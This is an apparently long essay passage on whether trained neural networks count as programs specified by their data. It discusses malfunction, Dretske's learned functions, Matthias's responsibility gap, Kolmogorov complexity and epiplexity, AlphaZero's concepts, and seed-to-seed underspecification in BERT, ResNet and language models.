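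*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) considers networks that have replaced older algorithms for jobs such as choosing the quality of a video stream and controlling congestion on the internet. Its software derives specifications from the behaviour of those older algorithms, and the researchers used these specifications to find several previously unknown vulnerabilities in leading networks. The method depends on having a trusted older algorithm. Since engineers replaced that algorithm to get better performance, the derived specification presumably has to be loose enough to let the network improve on it.

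### Whether an unwanted output is a malfunction

In his 1950 paper, Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine works as designed but produces, for example, a false statement. When a network gives an unwanted output, there is usually no error of functioning, because the processor multiplied the inputs by the weights correctly. The training code may have been correct too. If there is an error, it is one of conclusion, and somebody has to supply the standard for judging the output wrong.

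Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that one copy of a piece of software can't be defective in the way one toaster can, because every copy has the same instructions. A bad design therefore makes every copy bad. The same is true of copies of a network with identical weights.

Theories in the philosophy of technology differ on where the standard comes from. One identifies a thing's function with what it is physically able to do. An objection in the encyclopedia uses the example of a phone app that is supposed to block call centres but starts blocking the owner's friends. On that theory, the app would merely have acquired a new function. The rival theory identifies the function with what designers or users intended, so the app is faulty, as most people would say.

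Under the second theory, the wipers malfunctioned in the tunnel. But intentions are often hard to write down. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells people from other objects, a task with no obvious formula in terms of pixels. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) concluded more generally that a machine-learned component has no specification in the traditional sense, meaning one that settles whether its output is correct for any given input. Developers expect some wrong predictions and ask how well the model fits the problem overall. In *From Coding To Curing*, Angius and Plebe (2023) argued that deep-learning models don't count as implementations on any account that ties function to intention, and that people should assess their experimental validity instead of their correctness.

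That seems too strong. A car that fails to detect a child in plain view has made an error, and its developers could know this beforehand without having a formula for recognizing children. They had already decided what the right output was for every image on which people would agree. For other images, such as a person on a billboard or a reflection in a shop window, they may have decided nothing, and then an output is unwanted only in the sense that someone later dislikes it. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* also warns against exaggerating the contrast, since most ordinary software lacks a complete specification too. In practice, programmers do say that networks have faults, and *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) takes for granted that they do, like any other software.

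An unwanted output is therefore a malfunction when it breaks a standard that people had already decided the network should meet, whether or not the objective expressed that standard. An output can get a perfect score on the objective and still be a malfunction, as happened in later experiments with badly chosen objectives.

None of this affects whether the network is a program. Turner holds that programs must have purposes, but Rapaport (2019) rejects this in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*. If Rapaport is right, a network with no specification could still be a program, though it couldn't be an incorrect one.

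### Dretske on functions that come from learning

All of this assumes that standards come from people. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could supply them without any designer.

In *Machines and the mental* (1985), an address to the American Philosophical Association, Dretske argued that ordinary computers lack something essential to a mind. Their symbols mean something to the people who use them, but that meaning does nothing to explain how the machine behaves. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he explained how an internal state could acquire a meaning of its own. A fuel gauge's needle depends on the fuel in the tank, and its function is to indicate fuel because its makers gave it that job. A pigeon that gets grain for pecking a key when a light is red already has some brain state that occurs when red light reaches its eyes. The grain strengthens the link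 between that state and pecking because the state goes with red light. Dretske held that this learning gives the state the function of indicating red. If the state later occurs without red light, the pigeon has made an error, even though no designer intended the state to indicate red.

This might also apply to networks, because training changes weights for a similar reason: an internal signal went with high scores. But designers arrange the history. They choose the data, decide what to reward, and can rerun the training until they like the result, so the function may still come from them indirectly.

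But someone trained the pigeon too, and children's beliefs are their own even though teachers arrange much of what they learn. Dretske could reply that the trainer sets up the circumstances, while the link forms because of what the state indicates in those circumstances. By contrast, when an engineer wires the link by hand, her knowledge explains it. Turing made nearly the same distinction when he accused some teachers of cheating. Daniel Dennett, who argued with Dretske about this for many years, doubted that it should matter whether a useful inner state came from learning, evolution or an engineer.

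The reply works only partly for trained networks. When developers keep a network because a certain internal signal detects pedestrians, their intentions and the training history give the signal the same function, so it makes little difference which one we cite. The functions differ when a signal raised the score for a reason nobody wanted. If "dark image with streaks" happened to go with a wet windshield in the data, the signal may well have performed the function its history gave it in the tunnel, even though the wipers malfunctioned by the engineers' intentions.

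Dretske's account has a further problem, which doesn't depend on designers. A signal's history can't settle which of two functions it has if the training never separated them. If every streaky image in the data was also wet, nothing in the history determines whether the signal's function was to indicate streaks or water. The same is true of the two-weight network, whose training never separated its first input from its second. So Dretske's account gives a network a standard of its own, but that standard tends not to settle the cases the data left open.

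### Whether responsibility requires control over the details

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the best-known case that developers aren't responsible for what a network does beyond what they specified. He began with the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. An operating manual normally passes control from maker to user by stating how the device will behave. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

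Matthias argued that a learning machine breaks this arrangement because no manual can list what it will do. In one of his examples, an elevator that keeps adjusting to the traffic in a tall building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but couldn't have predicted or prevented that particular wait. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

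Matthias described programmers losing control in stages. A programmer writing ordinary code controls each statement. One using a logic language such as Prolog gives up control over the order of execution but can still read and correct the stored facts. With a neural network, people can only infer what it has learned by testing it. A system that learns by reinforcement while in use must be allowed to make errors to improve. At the last stage, the programmer has become a "creator of 'software organisms'". He also anticipated the statistical reply, writing in a note that having 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. He concluded that because society won't give up such machines, it faces harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

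His examples are strongest for machines that keep learning after they are sold. If a network's weights stay fixed after release, its makers can at least test the network that customers will use.

In 2017 Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio replied that Matthias had left people out of his account. They argued that the designers who gave the robot dog the goal of saving its battery and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles, and that releasing a machine that can hurt someone is a human act. They added that learning happens within limits people set, so a robot vacuum cleaner may take an unpredictable path but won't fly. This answers the case of the dog well, since its designers could foresee a child in an apartment. It is less convincing for the elevator, where the harm came from an ordinary function performed badly at the wrong moment, or for systems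 with a very wide range of action. The reply also shows only that the designers could have ruled out the behaviour, not that they specified it.

Daniel Tigard (2021) denied that there is a gap. In his view responsibility takes several forms, including being at fault, owing others an explanation and being open to sanctions, and the absence of one doesn't remove the others. Peter Königs (2022) asked defenders of the gap to say more exactly when it occurs and why it would be so bad. He thought the main worries about it could be answered.

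The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarizes Matthias as claiming that the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. But how much control they have depends on the decision. The elevator's maker didn't control which floor the elevator served at ten o'clock, but did control whether to sell an elevator that keeps learning, how long to test it, and whether to add one line of ordinary code that sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias concedes in a note that a maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point, though it is probably the one that most people who have been harmed care about.

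Outside computing, people are commonly held responsible for outcomes they didn't specify. A dog's owner doesn't decide that it will bite the postman, and often can't predict when, but she is to blame if she knew it was bad-tempered and left the gate open. The same is true of another of Matthias's examples, a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images where no pathologist is available. Its programmers set it up to avoid missing cancers, accepting more false alarms in return. They didn't specify which healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis, but those patients can reasonably ask them to justify the number of false alarms they chose to allow.

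## What information theory says about whether training adds anything

People can be responsible for a network's behaviour without having specified it, so responsibility doesn't settle where the behaviour came from. Samuel held that a machine can output only what someone put into it. Information theory, the mathematical study of how much a message or file can convey, gives this view an exact form. Two theorems, both inequalities, support it.

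### Two inequalities in Lovelace's favour

The first concerns what data reveal about the world. Let W be some unknown fact, X the data collected about it, and Y anything computed from the data, such as a network's weights. The mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. The data processing inequality is

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Suppose the engineer's spring could have any of four equally likely stiffness values, so she starts with two bits of uncertainty. If her measurements only separate the two stiffer values from the two softer ones, they provide one bit. The weights she trains on those measurements then contain at most one bit about the stiffness, however long she trains.

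Random numbers don't add information either. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), which defends the inequality against claims that models can improve by training on their own output, distinguishes randomness from information. A different seed can change the course of training, but it provides no information about the source unless the two are correlated.

This inequality applies to only part of Lovelace's claim, because a network can do surprising things without containing facts about the outside world. Shannon's measure of information also depends on probabilities. If the code, data and seed are all fixed, training has only one possible result, and an outcome that is certain carries zero bits, no matter what the trained network can do.

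The second inequality applies to individual files. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a file x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. A million 1s have low complexity, since a one-line program prints them, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. For training without any unrecorded randomness,

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

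where the code includes the architecture, objective and optimizer, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The proof is short. Anyone who has the code, data and seed can run them and get the weights, so together they already describe the weights. (If parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, a record of that order has to go into the description too.)

If a ten-kilobyte script generates its own examples, contains its own seed and produces a gigabyte of weights, the shortest description of those weights is at most about 80,000 bits, the length of the script, even though the weights take up eight billion bits. Almost no gigabyte file can be produced by a script that short, because there are 2^8,000,000,000 possible gigabyte files and fewer than 2^80,001 scripts of ten kilobytes or less.

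The inequality is about as good a proof as possible that "nothing comes out which has not been put in." But it doesn't show who put it in, and a language model's very large data term is mostly writing by people other than its developers. The inequality supports Lovelace most strongly when the inputs are small and people wrote all of them.

### What the inequalities leave out

Neither inequality accounts for the computation needed to get from the description to the result. By these measures, anyone told that 8,633 is the product of two prime numbers has also been given the primes, 89 and 97. Finding the primes is easy for a four-digit number, but for one with several hundred digits it is hard enough to protect encrypted messages.

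In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of computational work called logical depth. He first defined it as the running time of the shortest program that produces a file. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) illustrates it with the digits of pi. A short program can produce either a long row of 1s or a long run of pi's digits, but the digits take significant computing time while the 1s take almost none. A random file also has little logical depth, because its shortest program more or less contains the file and only has to print it.

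The first definition is fragile, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts, so Bennett allowed programs slightly longer than the shortest. If a file's shortest program has 1,000 bits and runs for a year, while a 1,010-bit program produces the file in an hour, then its depth is a year with an allowance of five bits and an hour with an allowance of ten. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) uses a refined version of the definition and constructs a series of files for which one extra bit of allowance changes the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

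Bennett also proved a slow-growth law. According to the summary reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), no deterministic process can quickly turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a random process is unlikely to, but either can do it slowly. So if a network's weights are deep, nobody could have obtained them soon after writing the script. A developer can't make weights deeper by adding a pointless delay, because depth is the running time of the fastest program of nearly minimal length that produces them.

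But depth measures only computation time, so a deep file may be useless. Nobody can measure the depth of a real network's weights, because that would require ruling out every short, fast program that might produce them.

### Epiplexity

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues proposed a measure that is closer to what people mean by learning something. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

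The definition starts from the cost of recording data with the help of a program that predicts them. An outcome to which the program gave probability 1/8 costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so good predictions make the record short. The program itself also costs bits to write down. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one with the smallest total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the data the source might produce. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|. The remaining cost is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], which is the part that still looks random to this observer.

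With invented numbers, suppose four programs compete to describe a million bits of data:

| Program | Length in bits | Running time | Cost of the data in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin flip | 100 | Seconds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses some patterns | 5,000 | Minutes | 800,000 | 805,000 |
| Uses many more patterns | 20,000 | Minutes | 790,000 | 810,000 |
| Simulates the process behind the data exactly | 500 | Centuries | 0 | 500 |

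For an observer with an hour, the second program is best, so the epiplexity is 5,000 bits. Without a time limit, the last program is best and the epiplexity falls to 500 bits. The observer with an hour has more to learn from these data, because only an observer with unlimited time can do without the patterns.

The definition separates structure from noise, and computing can produce either. Finzi and colleagues proved this for noise using a cryptographic generator, which stretches a short secret key into a long series of digits. The output's Shannon entropy is only the length of the key, but to any observer limited to polynomial-time computation, it has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Their theorems about structure are much weaker. Under a similar assumption, they showed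 that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data size, an amount they call very modest. The case that computing creates substantial structure therefore rests mainly on experiments.

Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers estimated epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method adds up how much worse the network predicted each new example during training than the finished network would have. This sum is the area under the loss curve above its final level. If the network needs 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2 bits to encode five successive examples during training, and the finished network would need 2 bits for each, the estimate is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large only when the loss falls gradually over many examples.

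The area is an estimate of the program's length, not a strict bound on it. A more rigorous method trains a second network on examples that the first one generates, and counts the bits needed to keep the second matched to the first. The area was typically several times larger than this count, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order. Both numbers depend on the architecture and settings, so it is safer to use them to compare datasets than to report them as amounts of knowledge.

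### Simple rules that are hard to predict

The clearest experiments used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and at every step each cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers used rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps and trained language-model-style networks to predict the final row from the starting row. They measured epiplexity for a test set of 100 million cells' worth of output and compared three rules:

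- In rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. On a row whose ends join, 48 steps merely shift the pattern 48 places. Networks learned this quickly, and both measures were low.
- In rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour, but reverses the copy if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on. The networks made no progress. The time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and there was almost no epiplexity.
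- In rule 54, a cell flips whenever at least one neighbour is on. The loss kept falling slowly as the researchers spent more computing, and the epiplexity was high.

Each of the three rules fits in eight bits, one for every combination of three cells, and they all take the same amount of computing to run. The length of a rule therefore did not predict how much a network could learn from its results.

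In a further experiment with rule 54, networks predicted the row after 64 steps. Some predicted it directly, and others first wrote out intermediate rows. With a modest amount of computation, the direct networks did better. Their epiplexity rose with more computation, presumably because they learned more of the moving patterns that the rule produces and what happens when these collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a network that wrote out every fourth row did best, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this network had learned the rule itself. Writing out fewer intermediate rows gave no advantage.

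Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton like rule 54, but in two dimensions. A live cell survives with two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive with exactly three. These rules produce gliders, small patterns that move across the grid, and glider guns, which emit gliders endlessly. A group at MIT found the first gun in 1970, disproving John Conway's conjecture that no pattern could grow forever. Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer who can't simulate every step has to learn such patterns, and that the number worth learning grows with the board. They didn't prove this or measure it for the Game of Life, so the numerical evidence comes from rule 54.

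They also found strategies in networks that were absent from the program that made the data. One experiment used random tables that give the probability of each of eight symbols following another. A short program drew a table, hid part of it and generated a sequence of 512 symbols. The network saw the visible part and had to predict the sequence. It had to infer the hidden entries from the sequence, which the generating program never needed to do because it had the full table. The network's final loss matched the lowest possible when combining two strategies, reading the visible entries and estimating the hidden ones from the symbols so far. Epiplexity was higher when the table was partly hidden than when it was fully visible or fully hidden.

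One can object that the researchers asked for this inference, since good prediction requires it. In the previous section's terms, they set the test and training found the method. But the experiment still refutes the simpler idea that a network trained to imitate a process can only contain what the process contains.

Higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee a more useful network. The same researchers trained networks on chess games written either with the final board before the moves or with the moves first. The Shannon information is the same in either order, but epiplexity was higher with the board first. After some further training, the board-first network judged positions more accurately but did no better at chess puzzles.

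### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the best real case of large weights from small instructions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a program the rules of chess and no human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A search procedure uses these to explore possible continuations and returns better-informed move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides, and the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The optimizer then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

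(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes bad forecasts of the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. No term refers to the value of a queen or the safety of a king.

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions. Google used 5,000 of its specialized chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program built on human expertise. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. During training, it also arrived at the twelve openings people play most.

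Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, whereas AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of weights. Because a short program can generate the weights, they contain almost no information by Kolmogorov's measure. A short program could even play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game and assuming that both sides choose their best moves, but nobody can run it because there are far too many lines. The weights are a substitute that a computer can run in a fraction of a second, and training them took thousands of chips.

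The *Criterion* paper holds that synthetic data help only when the process includes an outside signal, such as a verifier or an environment, while the epiplexity paper holds that computation alone can create usable information. The two claims are compatible, because the rules that score AlphaZero's games can count as an outside signal. But those rules take up only a few hundred bytes, which doesn't account for the strength of its play. It matters more whether the answer to a question follows from the rules or depends on facts about the world. Enough computation can show that a queen sacrifice wins, but no amount of it will reveal the stiffness of a spring that nobody has measured.

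McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts reflected in AlphaZero's internal activity, though none were there at the start of training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the line AlphaZero chose from lines it considered and rejected. They then dropped any concept that failed to help a weaker version of AlphaZero with new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of them, and of the rest they dropped another 27.1% that matched human games too well. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers and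 then tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn will attack it, then retreats it. The pawn's advance weakens the enemy king's position, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the square where it ends up.

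The evidence is suggestive but thin. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and each grandmaster saw only a few puzzles per concept. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so part of the gain may come from learning to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. But if even some of the gain is real, some of the world's best players learned something from weights whose shortest description is mostly the rules of chess, which they already knew.

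### Twenty-four answers and 256 rules

Labeled examples, unlike the rules of chess, can leave part of a network's behaviour open, and the amount left open is easy to count.

Suppose a clinic asks callers five yes/no questions and wants a network to decide who should see a doctor that day. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers. A rule assigns "today" or "not today" to each, so there are 2³² possible rules, about 4.3 billion. A doctor labels 24 of the 32 cases, and the network learns all 24. Each of the other eight could be assigned either label, so 2⁸ = 256 rules fit the data. Picking one rule from all the possible rules takes 32 bits. The doctor supplied 24 of them, and the other eight came from the rest of the training set-up.

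This is consistent with the Kolmogorov bound because the code and the seed are among the inputs. Together they determine which of the 256 rules the network learns, so two runs with different seeds may produce different rules. Some rules are more likely than others because networks have an inductive bias.

Researchers have measured this bias on problems of the same kind with seven inputs, which make 128 cases and 2¹²⁸ possible rules. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports that when a very small network's weights are set at random, without any training, the network produces simple rules far more often than complicated ones, especially rules that give nearly all inputs the same answer. A rule counts as simple here if a compression method can greatly shorten its list of 128 answers.

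*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) repeated the exercise with deeper networks and 100 million random settings of the weights, and varied the spread of the starting weights around zero. There are exponentially more complicated rules than simple ones, so a rule picked at random would almost always be complicated. With a spread of 1, each simple rule was so much more likely than each complicated one that the two kinds came up about equally often. With a spread of 8, complicated rules dominated. Networks with a spread of 1 also generalized better when the right rule was simple, but this advantage shrank as the right rule became more complex.

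One number in the training script can therefore affect what happens to the clinic's eight unlabeled callers. A developer may have copied that number from a colleague or chosen it because training ran smoothly.

### Whether an undescribed bias is an instruction

It seems doubtful that the developer instructed the network how to treat those eight callers, since she can find out what it does with them only by training it. A defender of the data-as-source-code view could compare the bias to a default setting, like the order in which a database returns the librarian's titles when her query doesn't specify one. But SQL's documentation covers that case, and the clinic's developer has no such document for her network.

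A bias can still convey a broad instruction. If she chose the narrower spread because she wanted simple rules, she did something like asking a decorator to keep the room plain, which excludes gold wallpaper but allows both white and cream. Suppose all 24 labels depend only on whether the caller is short of breath. Then a preference for simple rules determines the labels for the other eight callers, and most people would call an exception among them a fault. If the labels follow no such pattern, several of the 256 rules may be about equally simple, and the preference is not enough to choose between them.

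An installed bias counts as the developers' instruction only to the extent that they could recognize a departure from it. Beyond that, it is a cause of the network's behaviour that they put there, like the starting number in an honest lottery. They can turn the rest into a specification afterwards by approving or correcting each of the eight cases. This is quick for a clinic with five questions, but with 50 questions there are over a quadrillion cases, too many to check.

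### Theorems and axioms

Information measures that take computation into account answer one part of Lovelace's claim. A training run can produce usable information that nobody had before, even when a short script determines every bit of the result. Whether the machine originated that information is harder to say, and a higher epiplexity doesn't make the question easier. For example, the Game of Life has a great deal of structure for an observer with limited computing time, but nobody thinks the grid originated its gliders.

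Mathematicians have long faced a similar situation. In 1889 Giuseppe Peano published axioms for the whole numbers, and every theorem that follows from them was in a sense settled then. People still credit a theorem to whoever proves it rather than to Peano, because someone had to find the proof. It is less clear whom to credit when a machine finds the result. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. They received the credit, and they had worked out beforehand what each check needed to establish. AlphaZero's developers understood their training procedure just as well, but they had not worked out beforehand that the bishop should provoke the pawn.

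## Experiments that keep the data and objective fixed

If the data and objective are the program, training runs that share them should produce networks that behave alike. Researchers can test this by repeating a run and changing only the random seed. Since 256 rules fit the clinic's 24 labels, the resulting networks will probably agree on cases like those in the data and may differ on others.

### One hundred copies of BERT

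McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran this test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained model to judge whether one sentence implies another, using MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled with the correct answers. The seed affected only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

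On 9,815 new sentence pairs from MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average, and there were 526 pairs that all 100 copies got wrong.

The researchers then used HANS, a test designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. This works for "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", which does imply "The secretaries saw the actors". It fails for the pairs below, where guessing would score 50%:

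| First sentence | Sentence it does not imply | Worst copy | Best copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |

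For the first three kinds of sentence, some copies followed the shortcut at least 91% of the time and others usually avoided it, depending on the seed. But all 100 copies failed on passive sentences, so what the runs had in common, such as the data and BERT's pretrained weights, was enough to produce the wrong answer whatever the seed.

English speakers know that a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. The failures were therefore malfunctions by a standard that people had before training began, but the MNLI labels did not convey it firmly enough. McCoy and colleagues think many settings of the weights fit the labels about equally well, and that the starting weights and the order of examples decide which one a run reaches. They suggest using networks with stronger inductive biases, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. The broader data would help with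 grammar as the tunnel images helped with Tesla's wipers.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the copies that used the shortcut and the copies that did better lie in separate "basins". If each setting of the weights is a point in a landscape whose height is the error, the two groups sit in different valleys with higher ground between them.

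### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from misleading data, which should give every network the same fault, as seems to have happened with BERT and passive sentences. Underspecified training gives some networks a fault that others lack.

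Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two adjustable numbers, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts can only be used to estimate that difference. For example, with invented values, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts about 4.5%. Gradient descent can find either pair, depending on the value of D it starts from.

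Real networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 with 50 different random seeds. On ordinary photographs, its accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies disagreed on about 16% of ordinary photographs and about 51% of those in ObjectNet, a test that shows familiar objects in varied settings.

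For a larger classifier pretrained on far more images, those disagreements fell to 6% and 25%. Scale probably explains part of the drop, but all 30 copies of the larger classifier also started from the same pretrained weights, which would make them more alike regardless of scale.

The seed can also affect behaviour that people care about for moral reasons. The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies. The copies were about equally good at the task, so a developer looking only at the usual score would not have known how strongly her copy's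 ratings followed the gender balance of each profession.

### Whether larger models agree more

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by current standards, and the differences might fade as models grow. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers. But the copies agreed only moderately on individual questions. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%, two copies choose the same option about 62% of the time.

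Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed some of these models through training and compared the probabilities they gave to the next fragment of text. The copies quickly became more alike while they were learning how common each word is, then grew apart when they began to use context. After that, copies of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but those of the smallest did not. Predictions of real text improved throughout, even while the copies were growing apart. The copies differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and least on words like "the".

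Disagreement between copies seems to shrink as models grow, but slowly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement by how much better a group of models predicts text when their predictions are pooled. They found that disagreement is proportional to N^−γ, where N is the number of weights and γ lies between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model with ten times as many weights therefore has only 17% to 37% less disagreement. Some of their groups also differ in training data, so differences in seed don't explain all of the disagreement. The errors that all the copies share shrink faster, so disagreement makes up a larger part of the remaining error in larger models.

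Copies that branch off late from a shared training run differ much less than copies trained separately from the start. This matters for fine-tuning, which usually starts from a shared pretrained model. But a shared starting point doesn't guarantee agreement, as the BERT copies show.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the same pattern in speech recognition. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model with about two billion weights on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six seeds and identical starting weights. On held-out audiobook recordings, the share of words the six resulting models got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different dataset, it varied by 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. For Black speakers in a third dataset, the error rate varied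 by 4.68 points. An eight-billion-weight version, trained with three seeds, varied by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Training on more hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it.

These results fit the idea that data work like source code for the cases they cover. Outside those cases, the copies do different things, so they can't all be following the same instruction.

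### Addition on a circle

Copies can also reach the same answers by different methods. Interpretability researchers have looked for this in networks small enough to understand completely.

These experiments most often use modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because the count passes 12 and starts again. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to add on a "clock" with 113 numbers. The training data were pairs of numbers with their sums. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 7 comes between 6 and 8.

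From the weights and internal activity, the researchers worked out what the trained network does. It's easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock:

1. The network turns each number into an angle, so 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It adds the angles by multiplying cosines and sines, using the school formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and the matching one for the sine. Here the total is 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°.
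3. For every possible answer, it turns back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine of what is left. The answer 2 leaves 0° and scores 1. The answer 3 leaves −30° and scores 0.87.
4. It does this on several circles at once and adds up the scores. With 113 numbers, a wrong answer next to the right one is only 3.2° out and scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. On another circle, where each number is 40 places further round than the last, the same wrong answer scores −0.61.

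Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's activity and measuring what happened to its answers.

The researchers could recognize the formula because it is centuries old, but nobody had given the network this method, and the training data contained only sums. However, the researchers had fixed the right answer for every pair of numbers, including the pairs they held back from training. The network therefore resembles the librarian's database engine, which has to return the right titles but can find them in different ways.

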